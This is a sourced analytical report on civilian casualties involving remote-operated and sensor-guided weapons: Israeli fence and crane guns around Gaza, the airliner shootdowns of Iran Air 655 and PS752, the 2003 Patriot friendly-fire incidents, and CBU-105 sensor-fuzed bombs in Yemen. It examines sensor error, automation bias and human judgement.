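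- Ibrahim Mansour, 35, was collecting rubble at least 200 metres from the fence. The army said it had fired at the "main instigator" of a group tampering with the fence. A fellow worker said that four other men had approached it and left.
- Adnan Abu Khater, 16, was on a picnic hundreds of metres away. A friend saw a soldier step out of a vehicle and shoot.
- Bilal Oweidah was photographing deer near the fence. His cousin saw no soldiers and guessed that a sniper had fired. The army did not comment.

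Human Rights Watch does not attribute any of these deaths to a tower gun. A tower gun is unlikely in Abu Khater's case because of the soldier at the vehicle, and witnesses also saw an army vehicle shortly before the shots that killed Mansour. Nobody identified the weapon that killed Qdeih or Oweidah. The four cases are still useful evidence about the rules, since an Israeli colonel told Haaretz that the tower guns' operators fire under the orders for their sector.

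An Israeli army spokesperson said that armed groups had set off three explosive devices near patrols in the first weeks of 2014, and a gunman had killed a contractor repairing the fence in December 2013. Soldiers had killed four civilians and wounded more than 60 in these areas in 2014, but Human Rights Watch found no reports that they had shot any armed fighters there that year.

### The turrets in Hebron and al-Aroub

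In 2022 the army placed turrets made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter in the West Bank city of Hebron and above the al-Aroub refugee camp. The turrets fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*, software tracks targets and corrects for wind and distance, but a soldier chooses the target and the ammunition. The army said that it was testing the turrets and that they reduced inaccurate fire, partly by letting soldiers aim at less sensitive parts of the body.

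Precise aim can spare a bystander from a sponge bullet, which the Israeli rights group B'Tselem says can kill. It gives much less protection from tear gas, which spreads to everyone nearby however well the software tracks one stone-thrower. Residents of al-Aroub said they kept their windows shut and that the turrets repeatedly drenched the camp in gas without warning.

### Guns on cranes in 2026

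Hamas disabled many of the border towers at the start of its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, and Israel moved its positions deep into Gaza during the war that followed. A ceasefire in October 2025 left the Israeli army behind the "Yellow Line", which it marks with yellow concrete blocks. Residents and Hamas officials told Reuters that Israel had pushed the blocks forward (South China Morning Post, *Gazans uprooted as Israel expands 'yellow line' military zone*, 2026). By July 2026, areas with restricted access covered about 65% of Gaza's land (UN News, 2026).

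On 16 June 2026, the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights reported in *Ongoing Genocide in Gaza* that the army had put machine guns on "military lifters" at 23 locations in eastern Gaza. It said soldiers operated some of the guns remotely. Other reports call the lifters cranes, and the Gaza journalist Tamer Nahed put their height at about 30 metres.

Mounting a gun on a crane lets its operator see and fire at many more people than the old border towers did. StrategyPage describes those towers as about 15 feet (4.6 metres) tall. On flat ground, a three-metre wall one kilometre away hides almost two kilometres of ground behind it from a tower of that height, but only about 110 metres from a crane 30 metres up.

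Three days later, UNICEF said in *A child a day* (2026) that a crane-mounted gun had wounded a girl in her tent. The table separates the casualties that the sources connect with the cranes from others reported that week.

| Casualty | Reported circumstances | Was it a crane gun? |
|---|---|---|
| Girl, 12 | Shot in the chest in her tent | UNICEF says so, but gives no supporting evidence |
| Mohammed Abu Hassira, 19 | Fatally wounded on a street in Gaza City | Suspected: the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights says the area was exposed to the cranes |
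| Khalil al-Masri, 43 | Fatally hit in the head at a café in Gaza City | Suspected: the Centre calls the source unidentified and mentions both cranes and other positions |
| Three people, including a girl of 5 | Killed within two days, according to Nahed | Alleged on social media, without published evidence |
| Amir al-Bashiti, 13 | Fatally hit in his tent south of Khan Younis | Not attributed: the Centre mentions only army positions |
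| Zaki al-Qarra, 30 | Killed near Khan Younis while helping a wounded man | Not attributed: the Centre says soldiers shot him |
| Rayan Abu al-Ajeen, 3 | Killed as his father fled with him | No: soldiers in a house fired |

The published evidence doesn't establish that a crane gun caused any particular casualty. UNICEF's case comes closest because the agency states the cause outright, and it may well have had unpublished evidence from doctors or relatives. *Civilians in Gaza reportedly under fire from 'killer cranes' deployed by Israel* (The New Arab, 2026) and *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans* (Carroll, 2026) add little confirmation, since both rely on the Centre, UNICEF and Nahed.

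None of these four reports contains an Israeli army account of the cranes or the shootings. The army's side appears only in general coverage of the Yellow Line. *'Hamas is still working. They are entrenching themselves'* (Green Shaulov, 2026) quotes an officer who said his troops were "protecting the civilians, not the yellow line", presumably meaning Israelis who live near the border. *IDF troops say they can see Hamas operating beyond ceasefire line* (Ganot, 2026) reports that reservists complained in August that tightened ceasefire rules stopped them from striking suspects they were watching.

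The Centre and Carroll both describe remote operation, and there is no public evidence that a crane gun has selected and shot anyone without a human command. Some coverage suggests that the guns fire by themselves. *Automatic machineguns on cranes threaten death from above for Gazans* (Mohanna and Bigot, 2026) is one example, but every machine gun is "automatic" in the sense that it keeps firing while someone holds the trigger. Nahed's statement that the cranes "fire randomly and almost continuously" doesn't show that software chooses the targets either, because soldiers can fire that way too. It is unknown whether software alerts the operators to possible targets, whether the guns have an automatic mode, and who has to approve fire.

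### Why human control did not protect civilians

Poor visibility probably explains some of the shootings near the fence. Residents told OCHA and WFP that soldiers were more likely to shoot at them in fog or between dusk and dawn. This fits what the lookouts said about their screens, although soldiers may also be more suspicious of anyone who comes at night. A better thermal camera might have shown that Qdeih was an older woman on her own, but not that she was lost.

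Soldiers can also misjudge a person they see clearly. Residents thought that being a man, bringing a donkey cart or walking in a group of four to six increased the danger. The army said the group it fired on in December 2009 had four members, as many groups of farm workers do. At the fence in 2016, an Israeli soldier pointed out a man to Harris (2016) as a "Hamasnik", a member of Hamas. A sharper image could help a lookout tell an iron bar from a rifle, but it can't show whether someone belongs to Hamas.

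A better camera would help least where the rules treat presence in a zone as hostile. B'Tselem reports in *IDF's unmarked firing zone keeps farmers of Gaza off their land* that the army dropped leaflets over Gaza warning that it would take "all measures", including firing, against anyone who came within 300 metres of the fence. The army did not mark the zone on the ground. OCHA and WFP found that soldiers enforced restrictions up to 1,000 to 1,500 metres from the fence, so a farmer who obeyed the leaflet could still come under fire.

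If the target profile is "any person inside the line", better sensors only find more people to shoot at. Human Rights Watch argues that civilians do not become lawful targets by entering a forbidden area or ignoring a warning shot. The army's handling of complaints suggests that it applies a more permissive standard. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights filed about two dozen complaints between 2005 and 2013 and reported that none led to a criminal investigation. According to the UN human rights office, the army replied that it had closed the cases because the victim had broken the access restrictions or the fire was within its rules of engagement.

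One shooting in May 2010 is hard to blame on poor visibility. Mohammed Abu Wardeh, 22, was collecting rubble early in the morning about 400 metres from the fence, with 200 to 300 other workers. Many of them displayed white cloths to show they were civilians. After intermittent warning fire, a bullet went through his leg. OCHA and WFP do not name the weapon, but anyone watching the crowd through a reasonable camera would have had strong reason to think almost everyone in it was a civilian.

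A soldier told the Israeli veterans' group Breaking the Silence about a similar presumption during the 2008–09 offensive. He said soldiers assumed that a person watching them through binoculars was an enemy lookout, and that they would certainly shoot someone who stood 100 metres away with a phone. He also said that weapons operated by headquarters killed most of the people taken for lookouts. He mentioned helicopters among those weapons but not the fence guns.

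The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights accuses the army of firing on civilians as a deliberate policy. If an operator knows that a person is a civilian and shoots anyway, no camera will prevent it. The number of people hit in tents, streets and cafés is a reason to investigate the accusation, but a wound alone doesn't show what the shooter saw or intended. Some of the victims in 2026 may have been bystanders hit by bullets aimed at someone else, since a heavy machine-gun bullet can fly several kilometres past its target. A camera pointed at a man near the Yellow Line won't show a child in a tent far behind him. A ban on firing towards the camps would protect that child better than a sharper image would.

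Of these explanations, permissive rules have the best documentary support for 2009 to 2014, because the leaflets and the closed complaints record them. There is too little evidence to choose between the explanations for the crane guns, but the reservists' complaints in August 2026 suggest that commanders can restrain fire by changing the rules, without changing the cameras. The army could resolve some of the disputed cases if it kept the operators' video. It released footage from December 2009 to demonstrate a success, and similar footage of the shot that hit the girl in her tent might show whether a crane gun fired it and what the operator was aiming at.

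## Airliners shot down by air defence crews relying on sensors

The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers recorded what its radar measured, so investigators could compare the crew's beliefs with the data almost second by second. Nobody outside the Israeli army can do this for the shootings around Gaza.

An air defence crew seldom sees its target. It works out what an aircraft is from its course, speed and height, and from its reply to a coded radio signal sent by equipment called IFF ("identification friend or foe"). A transponder on the aircraft replies automatically with a number. Any aircraft can reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II, so a Mode II reply points to a warplane. A Mode III reply, or no reply, is much weaker evidence of the aircraft's type, because a warplane can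 reply like an airliner and transponders sometimes fail.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Iran and Iraq were at war in 1988, and American warships were protecting oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors, after the ship's captain chose not to fire (Bode and Watts, 2021, *Meaning-less Human Control*). The Navy then gave captains more freedom to shoot first. By July 1988 Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and American commanders expected an attack around the 4 July holiday.

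That morning Iranian gunboats fired at the Vincennes's helicopter. The ship was shelling the boats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, and headed towards the ship. The table is based on the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Aegis is the system that connects the ship's radar, computers and weapons. Distances are in nautical miles.

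| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New aircraft 47 miles away, answering 6760 in Mode III | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles, Mode III only | The identification supervisor reports a Mode II answer linked to Iranian F-14s, and another man tags the aircraft "F-14" on a large screen |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | The ship tells its commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away. One officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge him |
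| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles | The captain holds fire. Some of the crew later remember the aircraft starting to descend |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles | An operator begins calling out a falling altitude |
| 06:54 | 12,950 feet at 10 miles, 385 knots | The captain fires two missiles. The ship later reports an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet. It had climbed continuously since take-off and was inside its air corridor, about three miles from the centreline. The warship's captain, Will Rogers, had found that distance suspicious because the airliners he had seen before kept to the middle.

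The F-14 label came from an IFF answer that probably belonged to another aircraft. The supervisor's IFF equipment accepted answers only from a distance he set, and this setting did not automatically follow the selected aircraft. He left it at the distance of Bandar Abbas airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. A military aircraft parked at the airport could have answered instead, because radio signals were travelling unusually far that day. Aegis, which matches each answer to a particular aircraft, never linked a Mode II answer to the airliner, but people all over the control room had already heard the F-14 label.

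The reported dive is harder to explain, because the readouts on the operators' consoles showed the altitude rising. The tactical information coordinator, who reported the dive most insistently, was convinced that a fighter was coming and that his seniors were too busy with the gunboats to notice. He called out updates whenever the channel was free, and towards the end he was shouting. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously bends new information to fit what he already expects. Fogarty also considered the simpler possibility that the coordinator read out only the distance. Others may then have mistaken a falling distance in miles, such as "fifteen, twelve, eleven", for a falling altitude in thousands of feet.

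Bode and Watts point out that Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then renumbered it 4131 and gave the old number to an American aircraft far away. The inquiry ruled out the possibility that two aircraft shared a number at the same time, but anyone who called up 4474 after the change would have seen data for the American aircraft. The inquiry's timeline records that an operator did so for five seconds at 06:52, when that aircraft was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Its speed is suspiciously close to the 445 knots in the ship's report, although this may be a coincidence.

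The crew also made errors when recalling the event. One operator was sure that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet when it was 10 miles away, and said he could not get the figure out of his mind. The recordings show the airliner at that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when it was falling into the sea. The Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's version, which the tapes later contradicted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said that the plane was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its corridor.

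### Whether the right altitude would have saved the airliner

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because without the F-14 label the plane would still have been an "unidentified assumed hostile" aircraft that had left a military airfield, was closing on the ship and had not answered any warning. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information.

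Rogers's conduct supports Crist and Fogarty. His air warfare officer wanted to fire at 20 miles, but Rogers refused because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. He was still weighing evidence two minutes before he fired, so an accurate report of a steady climb could well have changed his decision. The pilot's silence troubled him, but it was weak evidence because the pilot was busy with take-off and two sets of air traffic controllers, and the inquiry thought he was probably not listening to the emergency frequency.

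The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same airliner from about 18 miles away. Two of its crew read the Mode III code and concluded that this was a passenger flight. They said they told the officer in charge, who did not remember being told. The captain of the Sides also decided the aircraft was not a threat, partly because it was not heading for his ship and he doubted that an F-14 could do much harm to a ship. So people could interpret the data correctly, but the Sides was not fighting gunboats at the time.

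The US government held that nobody on the Vincennes had been negligent and that Iran shared the blame for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. Crowe considered Iran mainly responsible. The Navy disciplined no one, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, it agreed to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. Iran maintains that the United States provoked Iranian forces and then recklessly shot down the plane, according to doc.surf's *Iran Air Flight 655*. The two governments settled in 1996.

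### Flight 752 and the misaligned radar

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. Crews had received repeated warnings from the air defence network that cruise missiles were on their way. The crew was using a Tor-M1, a short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle.

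The head of Iran's civil aviation authority first called it scientifically impossible that a missile had hit the plane. Three days after the crash Iran admitted that one had. Its explanation since then has been a chain of mistakes:

1. The crew moved the vehicle and did not realign its radar properly. The German broadcaster DW gives the resulting error as 107 degrees. Iran's final report puts the move at 04:54, a little over an hour before the flight took off.
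2. The operator detected the airliner and took it for a threat.
3. He could not reach his command centre.
4. He fired without approval, and then fired again.

The National's *Iran says misaligned radar led to Ukrainian jet downing* quotes the Iranian investigators as saying that the crew would not have targeted the aircraft if any one of these had been absent.

The radar's misalignment explains part of the mistake. The airliner was coming from the airport to the south-east, but on the operator's screen it would have seemed to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. Misalignment does not affect the distance, speed or height shown, however, and an airliner climbs steadily after take-off, whereas a cruise missile usually stays low. A Ukrainian critic quoted by Bode and Watts similarly said the operator should have recognised a civilian plane from its speed and altitude. An Iranian general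 said the operator had ten seconds to decide, which may be why he did not recognise it.

It is also unclear whether the Tor was in manual or automatic mode. Bode and Watts think it was probably manual, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software should not have confused them. If they are right, a person rather than the software misidentified the airliner.

Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, does not dispute that the operator probably misidentified the plane, but it objects to an account that covers only his mistake. In *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, a Canadian government team calls Iran's explanation incomplete. The team believes the unit had probably been operational for about six hours, during which someone should have detected an alignment error of more than 100 degrees. Iran says the unit was on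 standby until five minutes before take-off, which would have left much less time to notice it. The team also thinks it very likely that the unit's immediate commanders missed several chances to correct the alignment or stand the operator down.

Iran's military coordination centre had the flight's details, but *Command and Control Failures*, another part of the Canadian report, says Iran has not shown whether anyone passed them to the missile unit. Whether anyone did matters more than the quality of the radar, because the operator is much more to blame if he ignored the flight list than if he never received it. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) also asked why civilian airlines were still flying in Iranian airspace hours after the missile launches. The Prime Minister of Canada said in 2021 that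 the Forensic Team had found Iran's account "disingenuous, misleading, and superficial".

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three military aircrew. No civilians died, but the cases are relevant because the computer misclassified the aircraft and the crews accepted the classification, almost the reverse of what happened on the Vincennes.

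The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the jet's flight path fitted the Patriot's target profile for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, as it began its descent. The profile was very broad because it covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably without any warning in the cockpit, so it did not reply to the encrypted IFF signal. The battery could not send the unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

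The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, longer than the few seconds often mentioned in discussions of the system, but they had little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. The board of inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

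On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18 after a battery's system had classified it as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, criticised the "largely automatic" operating procedure and a friend-or-foe system that had already performed badly in exercises. It also noted how few enemy targets there had been. Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas the Patriots were defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

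These figures are a real example of how a small false alarm rate can still produce a high share of wrong targets. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about 0.005%. Yet the Patriots engaged only eleven targets, so friendly aircraft made up 18% of them, a share the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2%. The operating procedure might then have looked sensible, since it was designed for heavy missile attacks.

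### Trust, stress and lost skills

Experiments show that people readily accept a computer's mistakes. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated aircraft. Volunteers without a computer aid missed about 3% of the events they were supposed to respond to. Those with a usually reliable aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag. They also often followed its bad advice, even though working instruments in front of them contradicted it.

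In a more recent experiment that comes closer to air defence, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a person or an algorithm (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were not under fire, so the experiment is better evidence of who is prone to over-reliance than of how often a trained crew would be wrong. It does suggest that a short course on a weapon could make its operators trust it too much.

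Bode and Watts, drawing on the engineering psychologist John Hawley, report that the US Army reduced its Patriot crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War because it was so confident in the system's automatic mode. A 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire at the Tornado. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic "have atrophied". Hawley argues that automation leaves operators with fewer but harder tasks. They have little to do until the computer is wrong, and then they must make an expert judgement at once.

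The problem on the Vincennes was different, because its computer showed the correct altitude but the crew relied on one another's reports. The air warfare officer could have checked the readout in front of him, but he passed on what the petty officers were shouting. "I had no reason to doubt them", he told the inquiry. Three other men supported the report of a descent, though Crowe thought it unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently. If they were only repeating the first report, their agreement was weak confirmation, as with the lookouts and commanders around Gaza.

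Bode and Watts classify the Vincennes case as what people sometimes call "under-trust", the opposite of automation bias. But most of the men seem never to have compared the computer's altitude with what they were hearing, so they did not consciously reject it. Stress and lack of time made this more likely. Guns were firing, and a sharp turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment to the floor. Rogers had known of a possible air threat for about four minutes, but he spent most of that time on the gunboats and made the final decision in under a minute.

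### Supervision in name only

Bode and Watts use these disasters to argue that human control of air defence weapons has become partly nominal. They examined 28 systems and found that several short-range ones, in automatic mode, can engage a target about six seconds after detecting it. That is enough time for a person to press a button but hardly enough to deliberate. They conclude that control is real only if operators understand how the system chooses targets and where it goes wrong, know enough about what is happening around them, and can question the computer's output and stop the attack.

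Their argument fits the Patriot case best. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado were formally in control, since they could have held fire. But their training had hardly covered false alarms, they had a poor picture of the airspace, and their instructions were to react quickly and trust the system. The argument fits the Vincennes less well, because its crew mishandled correct information. Slower or less automated equipment would not obviously have helped them.

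Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. International investigators found that a Buk missile system brought from Russia had fired from territory held by pro-Russian separatists. Russia denies involvement. A Buk battery normally includes a command vehicle and a large search radar, but this launcher seems to have operated without them. Some experts think the crew mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport. An analyst quoted by Bode and Watts said that such a crew would have known little more than that something was flying at 33,000 feet. A person controlled the launcher but probably could not tell one large aircraft from another.

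Giving operators more control has a military drawback. After the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot crews needed specific permission from the Air Force before firing. Hawley wrote that this effectively took the Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile arrives too soon for crews to get permission. The Defense Science Board still recommended more human control, along with new software, displays and training to make it workable. More human control seems right where friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one, but it would be much riskier for a city under heavy missile attack.

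### How often people get it wrong

Defenders of automation usually reply to critics that soldiers misidentify civilians too. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. Commanders had knowingly accepted the harm in some cases, but the vast majority came from human error. The attackers either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for fighters, often because they saw hostile intent in innocent behaviour or linked intelligence to the wrong person or place. The paper also mentions the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, which went ahead although the hospital had reported its location and was on a no-strike list.

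This is good evidence that human judgement does not guarantee safety, and the paper argues that AI should warn people before they make such mistakes. It does not give a rate of misidentification, because that would also require counting the times soldiers looked at a civilian and correctly held fire, which armies rarely record.

The Vincennes inquiry contains something close to such a count. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. About 1,775 commercial flights passed through the main control centre in one week that July. If that week was typical, there were nearly 8,000 flights in the month, and the ships challenged roughly one in 4,000. This is not the rate at which crews would have fired, since a challenge is only a radio query. But a challenge could still endanger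 an airliner. One of the two, a British Airways flight landing at Dubai, nearly collided with another airliner after a frigate told it to turn.

The same figures help explain why the Vincennes crew was so sure that Flight 655 was a warplane. Nearly all the aircraft that ships in the Gulf challenged were warplanes, and in the second half of June crews had begun to meet F-14s. The crew had reason to expect another warplane, but this one was an airliner. A computer trained on that month's challenges could have learned the same expectation. To find out whether people or machines misidentify fewer civilians, researchers would have to test both on the same traffic, with as many airliners and as much confusion as there were that morning.

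### Sensor, display or judgement

The table groups the errors by where they arose. It leaves out the F-18 and Flight 17 because too little is known about what their attackers saw. The entries for Flight 752 rely on Iran's account and the Canadian assessment of it.

| Case | Sensor | Display and software | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Radar measured height and speed correctly | IFF readout could show another aircraft's answer, and the large screens showed no altitude | Crew reported a descent that the consoles contradicted, and the air warfare officer did not check |
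| Flight 752 | Radar alignment was off by more than 100 degrees | Airliner appeared to come from the wrong direction | Operator fired without approval, and his commanders did not catch the misalignment |
| Tornado | Aircraft's transponder failed | Overbroad target profile labelled a jet as a missile | Patriot crew trusted the label, as their training and rules encouraged them to |

A more precise radar would probably not have saved Flight 655. Crowe proposed a cheaper change, an indicator on the large screen showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. That might have stopped the false report from spreading, because everyone in the room could have seen it was wrong. A camera would have helped less, because visibility was 8 to 10 miles and Rogers fired when the airliner was 10 miles away.

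Better equipment would have been enough to prevent the Tornado shootdown. The British board found that a correct reply from the aircraft's encrypted transponder would have stopped the Patriot from classifying it as a missile. A narrower target profile might also have prevented this, at some risk of failing to recognise a real missile.

If Iran's account is true, an automatic alarm for a misaligned radar could have removed the first in the chain of errors that led the crew to shoot down Flight 752 at Tehran. Passing the flight list to the missile crew would have reduced the danger more, because it would have warned them to expect an airliner. If Iran had closed its airspace before it launched its own missiles, Flight 752 would have stayed on the ground.

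## Sensor-fuzed munitions in Yemen

A Saudi-led coalition used the CBU-105, an American sensor-fuzed bomb, in at least six airstrikes in Yemen between April 2015 and February 2016, according to Human Rights Watch (2016). The coalition was fighting the Houthis, an armed movement that had driven out Yemen's government. Once a pilot has released a CBU-105, nobody can question what its sensors detect, whereas the air defence crews who shot down airliners had at least a few seconds to question what their screens showed.

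### One bomb, forty submunitions

Textron Systems, a company in Massachusetts, made the CBU-105 for the US Air Force. Jenzen-Jones (2021), in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, describes how it works:

1. The bomb's tail steers it towards a chosen point and corrects for wind.
2. Above the target area the bomb opens and releases ten canisters, called BLU-108s, which descend on parachutes.
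3. Each canister throws out four disc-shaped submunitions, which Textron calls skeets, so there are 40 in all.
4. Each skeet spins in flight and scans the ground with a heat sensor and a laser. If the readings match its target profile, it explodes and fires a slug of metal downwards.
5. A skeet that finds no match should destroy itself in the air within seconds. If it lands intact, its battery should soon run out and leave it inert.

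The 40 skeets cover an area of about 150 by 370 metres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBU-105 SFW*. That is roughly eight football pitches.

The heat sensor can tell a warm engine from cooler ground, and the laser can tell a raised outline from a flat road. Using both prevents some mistakes, because sunlit tarmac may be as hot as an engine but is flat, and a boulder may be as tall as a car but has no hot spot where the engine would be. Jenzen-Jones describes the same principle in the BONUS, a Swedish-French artillery shell whose newer submunitions reject anything too tall, too low or too wide.

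Neither sensor can tell whether a truck is carrying soldiers or vegetables. Jenzen-Jones writes that older sensor-fuzed munitions have only a limited ability to distinguish military from civilian vehicles, and that newer ones do better. A tank has a different shape from a bus, so a narrow target profile could exclude buses. But The World's *Yemenis are terrorized by a weapon made in America* (2015) lists trucks among the skeets' targets, along with tanks and missile launchers. Armies and farmers often drive much the same trucks, and a better sensor would only recognise both more reliably.

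A Textron spokesman, David Sylvestre, said in 2016 that these weapons "are not intended to target human beings at all". The sensors cannot detect a person, but Jenzen-Jones explains that the warhead also throws smaller fragments, which widen the area around the target in which it can kill people and wreck unarmoured vehicles. Anyone standing beside a vehicle that matches is therefore in danger even if the skeet works perfectly.

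The number of submunitions matters too. A mine hits one vehicle, whereas a CBU-105 carries 40 skeets, each of which can hit a different target that matches its sensor profile. Suppose that three army trucks park beside a market where 20 farmers have left similar trucks with warm engines. If all 23 match and one skeet hits each, 87% of the vehicles hit are civilian, and the other 17 skeets explode in the air above the market.

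The bomb's first use in combat was much closer to what its designers intended. *Hockey Pucks of Death* (2003) reports that on 2 April 2003 an American B-52 dropped six of them on a column of Iraqi tanks heading south out of Baghdad. Nearly everything with a hot engine in a tank column is a military vehicle.

### Al-Amar, 27 April 2015

Hundreds of people from the surrounding area had come to the Monday market in al-Amar, a village in the northern Yemeni province of Saada. At about 11 a.m. a resident, Ayid Muhammad Haydar, heard an aircraft and saw about 40 parachutes in the sky. People fled, leaving their produce, cars and animals behind.

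The attack wounded two or three people. Haydar had heard of two, one a fighter, but staff at a hospital in Saada told Human Rights Watch they had received three, all civilians. The researchers could not find the wounded. The nearest military site that residents knew of was a complex two to three kilometres away, which coalition aircraft had apparently bombed dozens of times that day.

Some of the skeets never left their canisters. One photograph from the site shows a canister with all four skeets still attached, and another, in the Open Source Munitions Portal, shows a canister with two. Researchers also found six small craters in the asphalt of the main road, about the size skeets would make.

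The craters are hard to interpret. Skeets may have fired at vehicles on the road and missed, or found no target and self-destructed above the road. Jenzen-Jones lists as an open question whether a self-destructing skeet still fires its metal slug. If it does, both explanations would leave the same kind of crater. Human Rights Watch mentions no damaged cars, although people had left theirs behind, so there is no evidence that a skeet hit a civilian vehicle.

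Haydar also heard about 15 small explosions over the next two hours and about 20 more the following day. Other bombs were falling nearby, and nobody has established what he heard. If the explosions were skeets, they went off long after they should have been inert.

### Sanaa, 21 May 2015

The second attack hit a walled compound in a village about 20 kilometres south of the capital, Sanaa. The former president Ali Abdullah Saleh, then an ally of the Houthis, owned a house in the village. Ali Mohsen Maqula, a guard, said the attack wounded ten guards. He belonged to the Republican Guard, a military unit, so the wounded may well have been soldiers. The villagers closest to the walls had left after an ordinary air raid two days earlier. About 200 others had stayed, and Human Rights Watch reports no injuries among them.

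When Maqula came back a week later, he saw at least 20 unexploded skeets. A photographer who visited in September counted at least eight canisters inside the compound and three beside its mosque. Eleven canisters would mean at least two bombs, and two bombs carry 80 skeets. If only two bombs were used, at least a quarter of the skeets failed.

The nearest military base was 20 to 25 kilometres away, and no witness mentioned armoured vehicles. The coalition seems to have aimed at the compound itself. Nothing published shows whether the guards were hit by skeets that fired at their vehicles, by skeets that destroyed themselves overhead, or by something else.

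### Hodaida, 12 December 2015

The worst injuries came in al-Hayma, a fishing village about 100 kilometres south of the city of Hodaida. The coalition was attacking a port 1.5 kilometres away. The coast guard and Houthi forces occupied part of it, but fishermen and petrol smugglers still used it. From a hill, Muhammad Ahmad and six friends saw about 20 parachutes come down towards the port and, less than five minutes later, about 20 more. The wind carried some of the second group towards the village.

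One munition hit the wall of a house and sent metal through the room. Doctors had to amputate the lower right leg of Aziza Ahmad Ahdab, 42. Her daughter Salama, 4, was also wounded. In another house, Homadi Hassan Muliked, 15, lay on the floor when he heard the explosions and was then hit in the abdomen.

A man in a third house thought an object that broke through his wall was following him across the room before it exploded. Human Rights Watch points out that these weapons cannot detect people and that the canisters throw their skeets in all directions.

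The most likely cause is that the canisters came down in the wrong place. The steering tail corrects for wind only until the bomb opens, and after that the canisters drift on their parachutes. But drift alone may not explain how far off they landed. A canister that falls for one minute in a fresh breeze of 10 metres per second drifts about 600 metres, less than half the distance from the port to the village. So either the canisters stayed in the air much longer than the first group, or the second bombs had already opened well away from the port.

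A skeet may also have mistaken something in the village for a vehicle, but a house should be too large to be mistaken for one, and the witnesses describe munitions striking walls rather than firing from above. A photograph taken after the attack shows fishing boats burning in the port. Textron advertised the bomb for targets at sea as well as on land, and a boat with a warm engine might register as a target. But ordinary air strikes had begun an hour earlier, so those strikes could have set the boats on fire instead.

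### Amran, 15 February 2016

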